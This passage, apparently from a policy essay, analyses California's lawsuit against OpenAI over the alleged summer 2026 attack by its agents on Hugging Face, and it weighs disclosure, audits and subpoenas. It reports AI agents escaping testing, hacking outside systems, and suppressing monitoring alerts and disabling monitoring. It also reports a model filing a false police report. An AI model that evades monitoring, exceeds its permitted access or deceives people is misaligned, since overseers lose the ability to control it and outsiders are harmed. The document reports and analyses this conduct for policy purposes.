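On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page filing that accuses the company of poor safety procedures and "misleading statements to consumers and the public". The claims below are allegations. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and no court has ruled on it.

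The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on what OpenAI told the public. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and because the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

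The state has also used OpenAI's later publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. It also cites a research report published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

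These reports are good evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses by October. They are weaker evidence that the earlier assurances were misleading, because that depends on exactly what OpenAI promised, when, and what it was doing at the time. An assurance of "robust monitoring" could be true despite some failures, so it is much harder to contradict than a statement that staff watched every test and could stop it within minutes would have been.

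The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If it can prove this, it may not need to argue about what "robust" means, but outsiders could not have detected such a breach from OpenAI's website.

The introduction to the complaint doesn't mention SB 53 or name a particular safety framework. The two legal claims rely on older laws: the law of public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. SB 53 may fit the case badly because it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, although the state argues that a future attack might do that much. A company's ordinary statements about testing can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if they have nothing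 to do with catastrophes.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted every misled customer, the total would be far higher. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

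The meaning of the number 80 has already changed as people have repeated it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total may count an agent that opened a forbidden web page the same as one that broke into a server. If OpenAI had published the figure with a definition and a breakdown by severity, the public would have learned more and OpenAI would have been easier to defend.

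### Getting the unpublished half

A plaintiff with the public statement still needs to find out what happened, and states began trying to do this within weeks of the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in early August to keep everything relating "in any way" to the attack. Such requests matter because neither a published hash nor a court order can recover a deleted log.

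Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. California served its own subpoena in the autumn, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and in October according to IBTimes UK.

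California alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If this is accurate, OpenAI used its publications as a substitute for the evidence behind them. An investigator who asks for a test log and receives a blog post about the test learns only what the public already can.

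OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to the Associated Press, it also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. That is a fair point, since several of the facts now in the complaint are public only because OpenAI released them.

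The lawsuit may produce the missing records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before a trial could give a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. Myrow warns that the public may learn little if the two sides settle first. California should therefore ask that any settlement require OpenAI to publish the incident records.

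### When honesty becomes evidence

California accuses OpenAI of describing its safety too favourably. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other advocacy groups instead use their complaint to quote developers' warnings about their own technology, and agree with them. They cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They argue that companies that believe this, and have no reliable way to control their systems, must stop.

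These quotations are fairly weak evidence. An executive's estimate in an interview shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it has little bearing on whether his company ran a particular test carelessly. The incidents in the complaint, such as an Anthropic model submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police, are more relevant. The groups also face a hurdle that the state doesn't, because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

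Companies may conclude from both suits that they should publish less. OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring was useful to every other developer with its own agents, but within six weeks it was part of a lawsuit, so the next company to find such a flaw will consult its lawyers before writing anything.

This is a serious drawback, and mandatory disclosure reduces it. Anthropic put its warning about insurers in its share-offering documents because a company that hides a material risk from investors can face much worse lawsuits than one that admits it. Safety disclosure rules could create the same incentive. A court or regulator could also be more lenient with a company that promptly reports its own failure than with one that waits for the victim to report it. Without some such advantage, rules on false statements will mostly lead companies to make fewer statements.

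### Objections to relying on disclosure

The hospital can leave Tarnwick without any help from the state, so the most common complaint, that publishing achieves nothing unless somebody can punish the company, isn't quite true for customers. But Hugging Face and the Australian government, whose health statistics portal an OpenAI agent hacked into in June, had not bought the agents that attacked them. They had no contract to cancel and no certificate to read beforehand. When the people at risk aren't customers, disclosure needs enforcement, with a penalty large enough to matter to the company. A million-dollar penalty may frighten Tarnwick but is a modest expense for a developer with $500 million a year.

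Companies can also publish true results and leave out the bad ones. A law that requires a report on every new model doesn't prevent this if the developer chooses the tests. The index is a partial remedy, because every company faces the same questions and an empty answer scores zero. Registering each test before it starts is a better remedy. A regulator could require both without deciding what a good result is. Neither would help with a test that the company never planned to run because it expected to fail, so regulators should be able to add tests to the registered list.

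A developer can easily turn a certificate into an advertisement. Tarnwick might put "independently certified safe" on its home page, above a link that few people follow. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. "Certified safe" would be fragile even if every one of Desk's refusals was genuine, because the test covered only malicious software. The detailed certificate helps Tarnwick's critics, because they can compare the slogan with the scope of the test. A consumer regulator can also use the certificate to argue that the slogan misleads. Both would have much less evidence if Tarnwick had published only a seal.

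Small developers have some reason to worry about the cost. An outside audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels costs at least $300,000, which could be more than Tarnwick earns from Desk in a year. Tarnwick is exempt from SB 53 because its revenue is below the threshold. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have no such threshold, although they limit a small company's fine to the lower of the two maximum amounts. Most of what Tarnwick publishes costs it little extra, because it had to run the test and keep the log anyway. The outside auditor and the lawyers are the expensive parts. It would be reasonable to require the cheap parts of every developer and the expensive parts only where the possible harm is large. Revenue is an imperfect guide to possible harm, since a small company can build a dangerous product.

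The last objection comes from people who want more scrutiny. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded AVERI, the institute that graded Gemini's answers in the enclave pilot. AVERI argues that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because readers can't check whether a company's documents are accurate or complete, and the most important evidence is too sensitive to release. OpenAI's case supports this, because readers couldn't tell from its public assurances about monitoring whether those assurances were true.

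That is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't make publication less necessary. Auditors need a fixed claim to check, and a public claim is harder to renegotiate halfway through an audit than a private one. Their findings also have to reach somebody who can act on them. If Tarnwick's auditor can't establish how many times the company ran its test, and tells only Tarnwick's board, the hospital will go on relying on the 99%. If she publishes that finding, the hospital can refuse to renew until Tarnwick registers its runs.
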